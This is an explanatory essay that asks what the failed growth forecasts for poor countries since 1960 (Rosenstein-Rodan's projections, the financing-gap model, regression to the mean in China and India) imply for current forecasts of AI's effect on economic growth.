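# What failed growth forecasts for poor countries imply for predicting AI's economic impact

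## The question and the terms it needs

A growth forecast is an estimate of how fast an economy's output will rise. Governments use these forecasts to write budgets and set pensions, and aid agencies long used them to decide how much money a poor country could put to use. Economists began to produce them for poor countries in large numbers around 1960, as dozens of colonies became independent, and many proved badly wrong. Hopes had been high for sub-Saharan Africa, but its economies mostly grew slowly or shrank. Easterly and Levine, in *Africa's growth tragedy*, described the region's record from 1960 to 1989 as "potential unfulfilled with disastrous consequences". Several East Asian economies that the same generation of economists had been more pessimistic about grew at rates with few precedents.

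Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and AI researchers have published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), these range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. An extra 0.1 points would shorten that to 33 years, and an extra 30 points to two and a half. The question is how far the record of failed growth forecasts for poor countries should lower confidence in these estimates, high or low.

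*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, tabulates fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three points a year to growth. The lowest forecast, 0.07 points, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. Near the top, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached growth of 18 per cent a year in a simulation where machines learn to do all human work within twenty years. The figure of 30 comes from *GATE* (2025), a simulation model that the research group Epoch AI built. It is the total growth rate of the world economy in the model, about 27 points above the recent average of 3 per cent. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that 30 per cent is not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years.

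Economic statistics cannot yet show whether low or high forecasts of AI's economic impact are right. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on American productivity had been small up to about the middle of 2026. They thought the recent pickup in productivity more likely reflected causes that predate generative AI. Both points are consistent with low forecasts, but also with high forecasts in which the gains come later. In the simulations in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), almost all of the gap between a modest and an extreme outcome opens after 2027. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu conceded in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected, but maintained that firms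 were slow to adopt them in production.

### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP per head is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by population, and is the usual measure of how rich a country is. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked (or by the number of workers), so GDP per head can rise without productivity changing if more people take jobs.

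Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what added workers and machines account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more bread, labour productivity rises but TFP may not. Both rise if the bakers find a better way to use the oven they already have.

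AI forecasts come in all of these units, and the choice of unit changes the number. Cunningham's summaries include an estimate from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, in which AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP growth. The same estimate, restated as labour productivity, is 0.4 to 0.9 points, because firms that become more productive also buy more equipment. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed 1.5 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade. GDP in its model ended almost 30 per cent higher, nearly twice what 1.5 points a year would give by themselves. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is 0.66 per cent for TFP, in the comparison that MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out, and 1.1 to 1.6 per cent for GDP, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

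Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise in growth from 2 to 3 per cent is an increase of one percentage point, or 50 per cent.

### Levels, growth rates and compounding

Small differences in yearly growth compound, because each year's gain enlarges the base for the next. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent over ten years is about 0.07 points a year. Goldman Sachs's 2023 figure of an extra 1.5 points a year would make output about 16 per cent higher after ten years. The table compounds only the extra growth, so it shows roughly how output would compare with a path without AI.

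| Extra growth each year | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 0.7% higher | 1.4% higher |
| 0.7 points | 7% higher | 15% higher |
| 1.5 points | 16% higher | 35% higher |
| 16 points | 4.4 times as high | 19 times as high |
| 30 points | 14 times as high | 190 times as high |

Even the growth additions in the middle of the table are large in dollars. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) calculates that adding 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in a $32 trillion American economy would raise output by $416 billion after one year and by more than $4 trillion after ten.

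Yearly rates and ten-year totals are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers describes the difference between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, dividing Korinek's 18 per cent by the 0.71 per cent in an early draft of Acemoglu's paper. But Korinek's figure is for one year and Acemoglu's is a total for ten. The gap between the yearly rates is about 250-fold, and even that compares TFP with GDP. To avoid such mistakes, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest that readers first decide how much richer they expect to be in 15 years and then work out the rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make them ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

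A level effect is a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly rate of growth. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated both effects in a 2023 forecast that Cunningham summarises. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that such work is 60 per cent of the economy, which gives 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent more output, spread over ten years. If nothing else happens, output stays permanently 18 per cent above its old path but grows no faster than before. They then added a growth effect of one percentage point a year, because they reasoned that more productive researchers also speed up invention. With baseline growth of 1.5 per cent, output would be about 44 per cent above its old path after 20 years and about 75 per cent above it after 40.

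During the first decade, a one-time rise in the level of output is hard to tell apart from a lasting rise in its growth rate, since an 18 per cent rise spread over ten years adds 1.7 points to growth each year until it stops. The MIT Stone Center therefore warns that its yearly rates do not apply beyond the period for which it calculated them. AI Frontiers notes that earlier technologies of wide use, such as electricity and computers, mainly raised the level of output. Whether AI will also raise the growth rate lastingly depends largely on whether it can speed up research.

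### Catching up and inventing

Robert Solow's 1956 model is the standard account of why growth slows or lasts. Output per worker depends on machines per worker and on technology, meaning how well people use what they have. A country saves a fixed share of its income and invests it in machines, while old machines wear out. Each added machine per worker raises output by less than the one before. Under the usual assumption that output per worker equals *A* × *k*^(1/3), where *A* is technology and *k* is machines per worker, doubling *k* raises output by only 26 per cent. Wear grows in proportion to the stock of machines, but output grows more slowly, so eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines and output per worker stops growing. A country that saves 30 per cent of its income instead of 20 ends up about 22 per cent richer but does not grow faster in the long run, which is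 called a level effect. Output per worker keeps growing only if *A* keeps improving.

The model also explains why a poor country might grow very fast for a while. It has few machines per worker, so each new one adds a lot, and it can import methods that others have already worked out. This is catch-up growth. Countries at the technological frontier, those with the highest productivity, have few methods left to copy and must invent new ones, and their growth has been slow and steady. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), output per head there has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, according to MIT. Growth in East Asian economies reached about 12 per cent at its peak, a rate Epoch AI uses as a benchmark for its simulation.

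Most of the failed forecasts were about poor countries catching up with rich ones, whereas most AI forecasts are about the United States, which is at the frontier. The very high AI forecasts depend on a change to Solow's growth model. If AI can do the work of people, an economy can build labour, and diminishing returns weaken or vanish. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* identifies this expansion of the workforce as the cause of explosive growth in a range of standard models.

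### What counts as a forecast

An unconditional forecast is what someone expects to happen after weighing every possibility by its likelihood. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected such forecasts from economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in each group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with the 2.0 per cent that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. A bet can also express an unconditional forecast. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

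A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. Karger and colleagues also asked people to suppose that AI systems would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the experts' growth forecast rose to about 4 per cent. That is compatible with a lower unconditional forecast. Someone who gives the condition a one-in-five chance, and expects growth of 4 per cent if it holds and 2.1 per cent if it doesn't, has an unconditional forecast of about 2.5 per cent. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the 4 per cent forecast.

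A scenario is what would follow from a set of assumptions, with no claim about how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and write that they "are not predictions". In the modest one, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, and in the extreme one, growth reaches 15 per cent a year. GATE's figure of 30 per cent is also a scenario. Epoch AI recommends the model for broad patterns, calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable", and acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that some results under the default settings are unrealistic. Acemoglu, by contrast, gave 0.07 points as the most to expect within ten years. The two ends of the headline range are therefore different kinds of statement, and their average is not a number anyone has forecast.

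A planning target is a growth rate that a government or agency wants to reach, often published with the investment it thinks necessary. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly set poor countries the goal of 5 per cent yearly growth by the end of the decade. A missed target may show that the policy was weak or the goal too ambitious. It is a failed forecast only if the planners also expected to meet it, which was not always clear from development plans.

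### Ways of being wrong

Suppose a forecaster expects three countries to grow by 2, 3 and 4 per cent a year. If they grow by 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the forecasts are biased. Each is one point too high, so a reader who knew about the bias could correct them by subtracting a point. If the countries instead grow by 4, 3 and 2 per cent, the average forecast is exactly right but the ranking is reversed. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast would not correct the ranking, and an investor who had backed the country expected to grow fastest would have picked the slowest.

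A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow is overconfident, even if the middle of each range is about right on average. For example, ranges meant to contain the outcome eight times in ten might contain it only five times in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Widening the ranges, while leaving the central estimates where they are, corrects this kind of poor calibration.

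AI forecasts can have all three faults, though some of these faults are harder to check than others. The forecasts in Cunningham's table are single numbers or ranges with no probability attached, so nobody will be able to check their calibration. Ranking matters when forecasters compare countries, as International Monetary Fund economists did when they projected gains more than four times as large in Luxembourg as in Romania. A forecast for the United States alone can still be too high or too low.

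The case for humility is that economists forecast growth in poor countries with the best models of their day, and growth turned out much higher than forecast in some and much lower in others. Forecasts of AI's effect come from the same profession, use related models and concern a technology with no close precedent. On this argument, neither the 0.07 nor the 30, nor anything in between, deserves much confidence.

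## Forecasting growth from investment: the projections of the 1960s

The most detailed of the early forecasts came from Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Alacevich (2019) ranks him among the leading pioneers of post-war development economics. He was known as the first to set out in full the "Big Push", the theory that a poor country must build many industries at once so that each provides customers for the others. In January 1961, his *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1961) projected the output and population of about a hundred countries and territories to 1976, to estimate how much foreign capital they would need before they could grow without aid. He concluded that the flow should rise from $3.65 billion a year to about $5.7 billion a year for the next decade.

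### From investment to growth

The calculation uses the capital-output ratio, the number of units of investment needed to raise yearly output by one unit. Rosenstein-Rodan set it at 3 for nearly every country. At that ratio, a country that invests $3 million in roads, power stations and factories raises its yearly output by $1 million, and it must invest 12 per cent of its output to grow by 4 per cent a year. Economists call this the Harrod-Domar model, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Unlike Solow's model, it has no diminishing returns, so the thousandth factory adds as much to output as the first.

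Rosenstein-Rodan's calculation started from a growth rate that he chose for each country by judging its "absorptive capacity", or ability to use capital productively. He looked at how much the country had raised its investment over the past five years or more, and at whether it had saved a larger share of its new income than of its old. He also judged how well its administration could organise development. For this he relied on general opinion, and thought that businessmen, economists "or even average tourists" would largely agree about which countries had more promise. He gave no country a rate above 5 per cent a year.

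He then worked out how much of the investment a country could pay for itself. Poor countries saved little, about 7 per cent of income in Asia, but he assumed that they would save far more of any additional income. The share saved out of each extra unit of income is the marginal savings rate, and he usually set it at about twice the average rate. Foreign capital had to cover the remainder. For a five-year period the formula is

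F = (k × r − b) × ΣY + 5 × Y0 × (b − S0/Y0)

where F is the foreign capital needed, k the capital-output ratio, r the growth rate, b the marginal savings rate, ΣY the sum of the five years' output, Y0 the first year's output and S0/Y0 the share of it that the country saves.

Suppose a country starts with output of 1,000 and saves 7 per cent of it. Its growth target is 4 per cent a year, its capital-output ratio is 3, and its people save 20 per cent of any extra income.

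| Year | Output | Investment needed | Domestic saving | Foreign capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 120.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 1,040.0 | 124.8 | 78.0 | 46.8 |
| 3 | 1,081.6 | 129.8 | 86.3 | 43.5 |
| 4 | 1,124.9 | 135.0 | 95.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 1,169.9 | 140.4 | 104.0 | 36.4 |
| Total | 5,416.3 | 650.0 | 433.3 | 216.7 |

The formula gives the same total, about 217. The yearly need falls from 50 to 36 because saving grows faster than investment. If these rates held, saving would equal investment after about twelve years, when output reached 1,625. Rosenstein-Rodan called that stage self-sustaining growth, and aid could then stop.

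Because F is the difference between two larger numbers, a small error in either changes it a lot. If the capital-output ratio is 2.7 instead of 3, the investment needed falls by 10 per cent, but the foreign capital needed falls by 30 per cent, to about 152. Rosenstein-Rodan gave a reduction of about 21 per cent for the same change, and put the margin of error in his computations at 25 per cent either way. His data were poor. For many African countries he assumed an income per head and multiplied it by the population, and he called the results "guesstimates". For Ethiopia he used a population of 15 million, although the official figure was 20 million.

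The arithmetic also made very fast growth look unaffordable. To grow at 8 per cent a year, the country in the example would have to invest 24 per cent of its output while saving only 7 per cent. Taiwan went on to grow at about 8 per cent a year for half a century.

### What he expected and what happened

Rosenstein-Rodan distinguished one-off gains from sustained growth, in which a country keeps absorbing new methods and builds up its industry. He wrote that in Asia, India had almost certainly reached that stage and Pakistan most probably had. The Philippines and perhaps Burma might reach it in the 1970s. He thought no other Asian country was likely to do so within a decade. He expected output per head to rise between 1961 and 1976 from $70 to $110 in India, from $106 to $130 in South Korea and from $116 to $134 in Taiwan, in dollars of the time.

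The economic historian Robert Fogel later showed how wrong economists had been about East Asia. *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II* (Fogel 2005) gives the factor by which GDP grew in fifteen economies between 1950 and 1999, based on World Bank data and Angus Maddison's estimates of national incomes over centuries. Nine of the fifteen also appear in Rosenstein-Rodan's projections. The table below converts both sets of figures into average yearly growth rates. It also includes growth in output per head from 1965 to 1990 for the economies covered in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, a tabulation of World Bank data.

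| Economy | Output, projected 1961–76 | Output, actual 1950–99 | Output per head, projected 1961–76 | Output per head, actual 1965–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.0% | 4.4% | 3.1% | – |
| Hong Kong | 4.6% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Malaya (later Malaysia) | 4.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Singapore | 4.0% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Taiwan | 3.7% | 8.2% | 1.0% | – |
| South Korea | 3.5% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
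| Thailand | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Spain | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% | – |
| Indonesia | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The periods differ, so gaps of half a point mean little, but most of the gaps are much larger. Eight of the nine economies grew faster than he projected, and South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew about twice as fast. India, which he expected to grow fastest, grew slowest, and the correlation between the two output columns is about zero. Without India it would be about 0.4, so that one misjudgement accounts for much of the failure to rank the economies correctly. The nine are also not a representative sample of his hundred cases. Fogel chose them largely to illustrate the rise of East Asia, and left out Pakistan, the Philippines and Burma.

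Rosenstein-Rodan's projections look better when averaged across countries. His regional totals imply growth of 4.2 per cent a year for all underdeveloped countries together. This lies between the actual rates for 1960 to 1975, which the Commonwealth of Nations, using World Bank data, put at 3.1 per cent in low-income countries and 6 per cent in middle-income ones. But he had expected India, Pakistan and Burma, all very poor, to grow by 4.5 to 5 per cent, faster than most of the richer countries on his list.

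### Africa, Asia and the Soviet Union

Other economists made similar mistakes. Easterly and Levine recount that in the 1960s the World Bank's chief economist listed seven African countries that clearly had the potential to grow by 7 per cent a year or more. Income per head then fell in all seven. A claim about potential is weaker than a forecast, since a country can fail to realise its potential, but a lender reading it would have taken it as encouragement. Easterly and Levine add that a leading textbook of the time ranked Africa's growth potential above East Asia's.

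Opinion about Asia was gloomier. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal published *Asian Drama* in 1968. According to Akbar Noman and Joseph Stiglitz in *Good Growth and Governance for Africa*, he thought the continent's prospects rather dismal just as it was beginning the fastest sustained growth in the world. Fogel reports that one of Myrdal's reasons was that India's culture promoted asceticism and so weakened the desire for gain that had driven growth in Western Europe. For some time, Myrdal was more accurate about India than Rosenstein-Rodan. Output per head in South Asia grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1965 to 1990, well below the 3.1 per cent that Rosenstein-Rodan had projected for India.

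Fogel recalls that economists in the 1970s knew incomes in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were rising, but many thought the fast growth was a fluke and could not last. Their doubt was reasonable, because very fast growth usually slows down, but in these cases they expected the slowdown decades too early.

Forecasts for the Soviet Union, by contrast, were too high. Paul Samuelson wrote the most widely used economics textbook in American universities. In its 1961 edition, he predicted that Soviet national income would overtake that of the United States possibly by 1984 and probably by 1997, according to a passage from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* reproduced in the Adam Smith Institute's *Persistent fallacies*. In the 1980 edition, he moved the dates to 2002 and 2012. Fogel describes a game in which economists of the 1960s and 1970s guessed the year when Soviet income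 per head would catch up with American income per head. They wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had the faster long-run growth rate. In the 1980s, some began to play the same game with Japan.

Fogel calls the forecasts made at the end of the war "uniformly too pessimistic". Later ones were not, as the Soviet game shows, but early expectations for the world as a whole were indeed low. *A Half Century of Development* (Cooper 2004) reviews what economists wrote in the 1940s and 1950s. W. Arthur Lewis, who later won a Nobel prize for work on development, wrote in 1955 that raising output by 2 per cent a year in a country whose population grew by 1.5 per cent was "no mean feat". That is growth of 0.5 per cent per head. In 1942 the Australian statistician Colin Clark projected world growth to 1960 at 2.2 per cent per head, or 1.5 per cent if savings ran short. Actual growth per head was 2.8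 per cent in the 1950s, by Maddison's estimate, and averaged 2.1 per cent over the whole half century. Cooper adds that Africa grew by only 1 per cent per head from 1950 to 2001, which was high by historical standards but far below other regions.

### Easterly's test of the financing gap

Rosenstein-Rodan's F, the investment needed minus domestic saving, later became known as the financing gap. Boianovsky, a historian of economic thought, notes that most development economists of the 1950s rejected the Harrod-Domar model as an explanation of why countries develop. Planners still used a version of its equation to calculate capital requirements. Domar's 1946 article was about investment and short recessions in the United States, not about poor countries.

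Economists kept using the formula after the theory behind it had fallen out of favour. In *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999), William Easterly, then an economist at the World Bank, traced its history and tested it. According to Easterly, Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout gave the standard account in 1966, and the Bank put Chenery's version on a computer in 1971. By the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of the Bank's country economists used some variant. They picked a target growth rate, often 7 per cent, multiplied it by a capital-output ratio to get the investment needed, subtracted what the country could finance, and presented the difference to aid donors. Easterly describes the $1 trillion of aid that poor countries received between 1960 and 1994 as one of the largest policy experiments ever based on an economic model.

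The model implies that each extra dollar of aid raises investment by at least a dollar. Easterly tested this with data on 88 aid recipients from 1965 to 1995, estimating for each country how investment moved with aid, both as shares of GDP. Only six countries matched this prediction. Two of them, Hong Kong and China, had received almost no aid, and the others were Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka. In 53 of the 88, investment tended to be lower when aid was higher. That does not prove that aid reduces investment, since a drought, for example, can cut investment and bring in aid at the same time. Easterly stresses that he was testing whether aid and investment moved together as users of the model expected, not whether aid works.

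It also implies that growth is proportional to investment. For 138 countries, Easterly estimated how growth in one year depended on the share of GDP invested the year before. To pass, a country needed a clear positive link, no growth unexplained by investment, and a capital-output ratio between 2 and 5, the range planners commonly used. Four passed: Israel, Liberia, Tunisia and the French island of Réunion. In 61 countries the estimated link was negative. Only Tunisia passed both tests, and Easterly points out that one success in so many trials could easily be luck.

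Defenders of the model argued that investment is necessary for growth even if it is not sufficient. Easterly tested this on years in which countries grew by 7 per cent or more. With a capital-output ratio of 3.5, such growth should require investment of 24.5 per cent of GDP. Only 9 per cent of the fast-growing years followed a year with that much investment. The share was 11 per cent when he used four-year averages.

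He then combined the two links to calculate how fast each country would have grown if the model had been right. He took the share of GDP that the country invested in the first year, added any increase in aid as a share of GDP, divided the total by 3.5 and subtracted population growth. The model put Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania, Mozambique and Zambia among the fastest growers, but they did disastrously. It did not pick out Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which grew very fast. Across all recipients, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative.

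Zambia, the best-known case, began with a high investment rate and received a great deal of aid, so the model implied that it would become an industrialised country. Instead, it remained one of the poorest in the world. Investment fell as aid rose, and the remaining investment brought little growth. Easterly acknowledges that Zambia is one of the worst-predicted cases, so the model's typical error was smaller.

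Most of his tests cover growth one to four years ahead, because the Bank used the model over that horizon. He notes that other researchers had generally found a robust link between investment and growth over longer periods. Rosenstein-Rodan worked with five-year periods and warned that the capital-output ratio might vary a good deal from one to the next, but he expected it to be roughly 3 in the long run. The yearly regressions are therefore stronger evidence against the Bank's practice in the 1990s than against the 1961 projections. But the model's predictions were also poor when compared with actual growth from 1961 to 1992.

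### Were the failures hand-picked?

The 1961 figures can be defended as planning assumptions. Rosenstein-Rodan admitted that some of his savings rates were "desirable targets rather than present trends". He took India's 5 per cent growth rate from its government's Third Five-Year Plan, but thought 4.5 per cent more likely for 1961 to 1966 because Indians might save less than the plan assumed. All his growth forecasts were also conditional on foreign capital arriving in the amounts he calculated, so a country that never received the money is not a fair test of them.

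This helps to explain why he was too optimistic about India. It does little to explain why he was too pessimistic about South Korea, since planners who mistake their hopes for forecasts produce numbers that are too high. His figures for East Asia were low because he wrongly judged that those countries could not put much more capital to good use.

The charge that critics chose the worst cases arose from a 2012 post by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on their *Why Nations Fail* blog. They showed some of Rosenstein-Rodan's projections and concluded that he had got growth "almost completely wrong". They noted that Liberia and Haiti had become poorer since 1961 and that Angola, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda had not done well either. *Why predictions fail*, a reply on the development economics blog Aid Thoughts, objected that they had shown only a subset of the projections. Its author guessed that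 the full set would look less damning and asked whether someone would do the calculations.

The full tables support part of the objection. Rosenstein-Rodan projected growth per head of only 1.0 per cent a year for Haiti and 1.3 per cent for Liberia. He also wrote that no African country was highly likely to reach sustained growth within ten years, which was closer to what happened than the optimism of the World Bank's chief economist. He expected Spain to reach sustained growth within a decade, and its GDP grew faster between 1950 and 1999 than that of any of the other four European countries in Fogel's table. However, his ranking within Latin America was poor. He expected almost no growth per head in Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Panama, and ranked them below Haiti, but all three did better than Haiti.

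The end date of the comparison matters as much as the choice of countries. Rosenstein-Rodan's projections stopped in 1976, but Acemoglu and Robinson compared them with incomes half a century later. He had projected growth of 3.2 per cent a year for Africa, including Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. Noman and Stiglitz put growth in sub-Saharan Africa at around 5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1975, so in 1976 his projection for the continent would have looked too pessimistic. Africa's stagnation came afterwards, and by 2000 its income per head was not much higher than in 1960.

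That objection doesn't apply to Easterly's test, which used every country with enough data. The model did no better across all of them than in the anecdotes. Easterly's regressions are therefore better evidence that errors were common, though the anecdotes show how large an error could be.

Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that the main reason for the failure was that Rosenstein-Rodan "completely ignored the role of institutions and politics". By institutions they mean the rules that decide who holds power and who gains from economic activity. "Completely" is an overstatement. Rosenstein-Rodan wrote that economic factors were necessary but not sufficient for sustained growth, and that non-economic factors would decide the future of Rhodesia and Nyasaland, a federation that included present-day Zambia. His estimate of absorptive capacity also took account of the quality of a country's administration.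 But the formula has no term for any of this, and his judgements about administration were impressions.

Aid Thoughts accepted that the forecast should have taken institutions into account but denied that its failure shows they were the main thing missing. The forecast had also left out geography, natural resources, health and the prices of export crops and minerals. When a forecast omits many things that matter, its failure cannot show which omission caused it. To support their diagnosis, Acemoglu and Robinson would need a forecast that included institutions and did better on the same countries. Blattman, a development economist who largely sides with them, concedes that his field has little hard proof of which specific institutions matter, and why.

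Such a forecast would have been hard to make in 1961. Noman and Stiglitz recall that East Asia had recently been through the Chinese revolution, the Korean War and an insurgency in Malaya, and the war in Vietnam was years from ending, while Africa was winning independence under leaders who inspired high hopes. A forecaster who had given politics more weight might well have been even more optimistic about Africa and more pessimistic about East Asia.

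## Why past growth says little about future growth

A forecaster can also skip theory and assume that a country will keep growing at the rate of the past ten years. Economists did roughly this when they guessed the year Soviet incomes would catch up with American ones. The method works only if growth is persistent, meaning that countries that grow fast in one period tend to grow fast in the next. If growth were completely persistent, a country's growth rate over the last decade would be the best forecast for the next, and if it were not persistent at all, the best forecast for every country would be the average across all countries.

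Actual persistence in growth rates is low, so they regress to the mean. After unusually fast or slow growth, a country usually grows at a rate nearer the average. The statistician Francis Galton described the same pattern in heights in 1886, when he showed that the children of tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. The pattern appears whenever an outcome depends partly on lasting causes and partly on luck. The fastest-growing countries of a decade have mostly had good luck as well as good policies, and the luck doesn't usually repeat. Growth rates need not become more alike over time, because other countries have good luck in later decades.

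### Unstable growth in stable countries

Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, compared countries' growth in output per worker in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that countries kept the same relative growth rates. Botswana and four East Asian economies were the main exceptions, and leaving them out halved the correlation. The correlation was also low over longer periods. For 23 countries with data back to 1870, it was 0.12 between one 30-year period and the next, though that figure varies a good deal with the choice of countries.

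Errors in GDP data could also make growth look less persistent than it is. If officials overestimate GDP in 1970, growth looks too fast before that year and too slow after it. Easterly and his co-authors checked for this by leaving a gap of a year or more between the periods, so that no GDP figure counted in both, and found that persistence did not rise.

The characteristics that economists use to explain growth, such as investment and school enrolment, were far more stable than growth, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across decades. Because growth is less stable, these traits can explain only part of it. If growth is the sum of a permanent trait and temporary luck, its correlation between decades equals the share of its variation that the trait accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means that permanent traits explain at most 30 per cent of the differences in growth between countries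 in a given decade. If the traits have a correlation of 0.8 across decades, the ceiling is 0.3/0.8, or about 38 per cent. With a growth correlation of 0.1, it is about 13 per cent. These ceilings hold even if economists have found every relevant trait and measured it perfectly, provided that each trait's effect on growth stays the same.

Easterly and colleagues offered two interpretations. One is that luck matters a great deal, even over ten years. They found that changes in the terms of trade, the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, had a large effect. In the 1980s, a gain worth 1 per cent of GDP a year was associated with growth 0.85 percentage points faster. In that decade, such shocks, together with wars, debt crises and changes in aid, explained more of the variation in growth than policies did, but in the 1970s they explained less.

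The other interpretation is that traits determine how rich a country is relative to others, while worldwide technology determines how fast all of them grow in the long run. In Solow's model, for example, a higher savings rate raises a country's income level but not its long-run growth rate. This interpretation would explain why the ranking of countries by income changed so little. The correlation between income per head in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92, although growth rates varied widely between those years.

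A country's stable characteristics are easy to forecast, but they cannot explain why its growth speeds up or slows down. Characteristics that change quickly might explain it, but a forecaster would have to predict them first.

### The forecast for China and India

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had both worked on the 1993 study. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), they used these findings to make a forecast. By then most forecasters expected China and India to keep growing fast for decades. The OECD had projected yearly growth per head of 6.6 per cent for China and 6.7 per cent for India up to 2030.

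They first compared each country's growth in GDP per head in one decade with its growth in the decade before. In the table, the slope is how much of a one-point difference in growth lasted into the next decade. R-squared is the share of the variation in growth that past growth accounts for.

| Decade predicted | Countries | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 66 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 1970s | 108 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
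| 1980s | 142 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 1990s | 142 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 2000s | 142 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Past growth therefore left between 87 and 94 per cent of the variation in later growth unexplained. It explained even less over longer gaps, and the correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was about zero.

The equation for the 2000s is

growth = 0.023 + 0.205 × growth in the previous decade

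China's GDP per head grew by 9.74 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010. For the following decade, the equation predicts growth of 0.023 + 0.205 × 0.0974 = 0.043, or 4.3 per cent a year. It predicts 3.5 per cent for India, which had grown by 6.0 per cent, and 2.3 per cent for a country that had not grown at all. The gap between China and the country with no growth therefore falls from nearly ten percentage points to two.

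Their fuller equation also included income, because poorer countries had recently been growing faster than richer ones. It predicted that China would grow 5.0 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023. They then put that forecast, and the income it implied, back into the equation and got 3.3 per cent a year for the following decade. For India the figures were 4.2 and 3.9 per cent. They calculated that by 2033 the combined GDP of the two countries would be about $42 trillion lower if growth regressed to the mean than if it continued at its old pace.

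Pritchett and Summers expected rapid growth to slow mainly "because that is what rapid growth does". They did not claim to know the cause, and they thought that anyone who expected rapid growth to continue should have to explain why. They also found that booms lasted longer than slumps between 1980 and 2011, with a slope of 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for the rest. Even with the higher slope, the growth forecast was only about 5 per cent for China and 3.8 per cent for India.

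Hsieh (2013), who commented on the paper at a conference, objected that parts of it read as if growth were simply the outcome of a statistical process. He also thought the kind of slowdown mattered more than whether one happened. South Korea and Taiwan slowed down after becoming fairly rich, but Brazil slowed down while it was still fairly poor.

### Who was closer

A decade later, we can check the forecasts. The outcomes below are calculated from World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China* and *Constant GDP per capita for India*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. All numbers are yearly growth in GDP per head.

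| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2000–10 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Forecast from past growth alone, next decade | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Forecast from past growth and income, 2013–23 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Forecast allowing for country size, next decade | 2.8–3.3% | 3.0–3.7% |
| **Actual, 2013–23** | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| IMF forecast, 2014–18 | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| **Actual, 2014–18** | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| OECD forecast, 2011–30 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
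| **Actual, 2011–24** | 5.8% | 4.9% |

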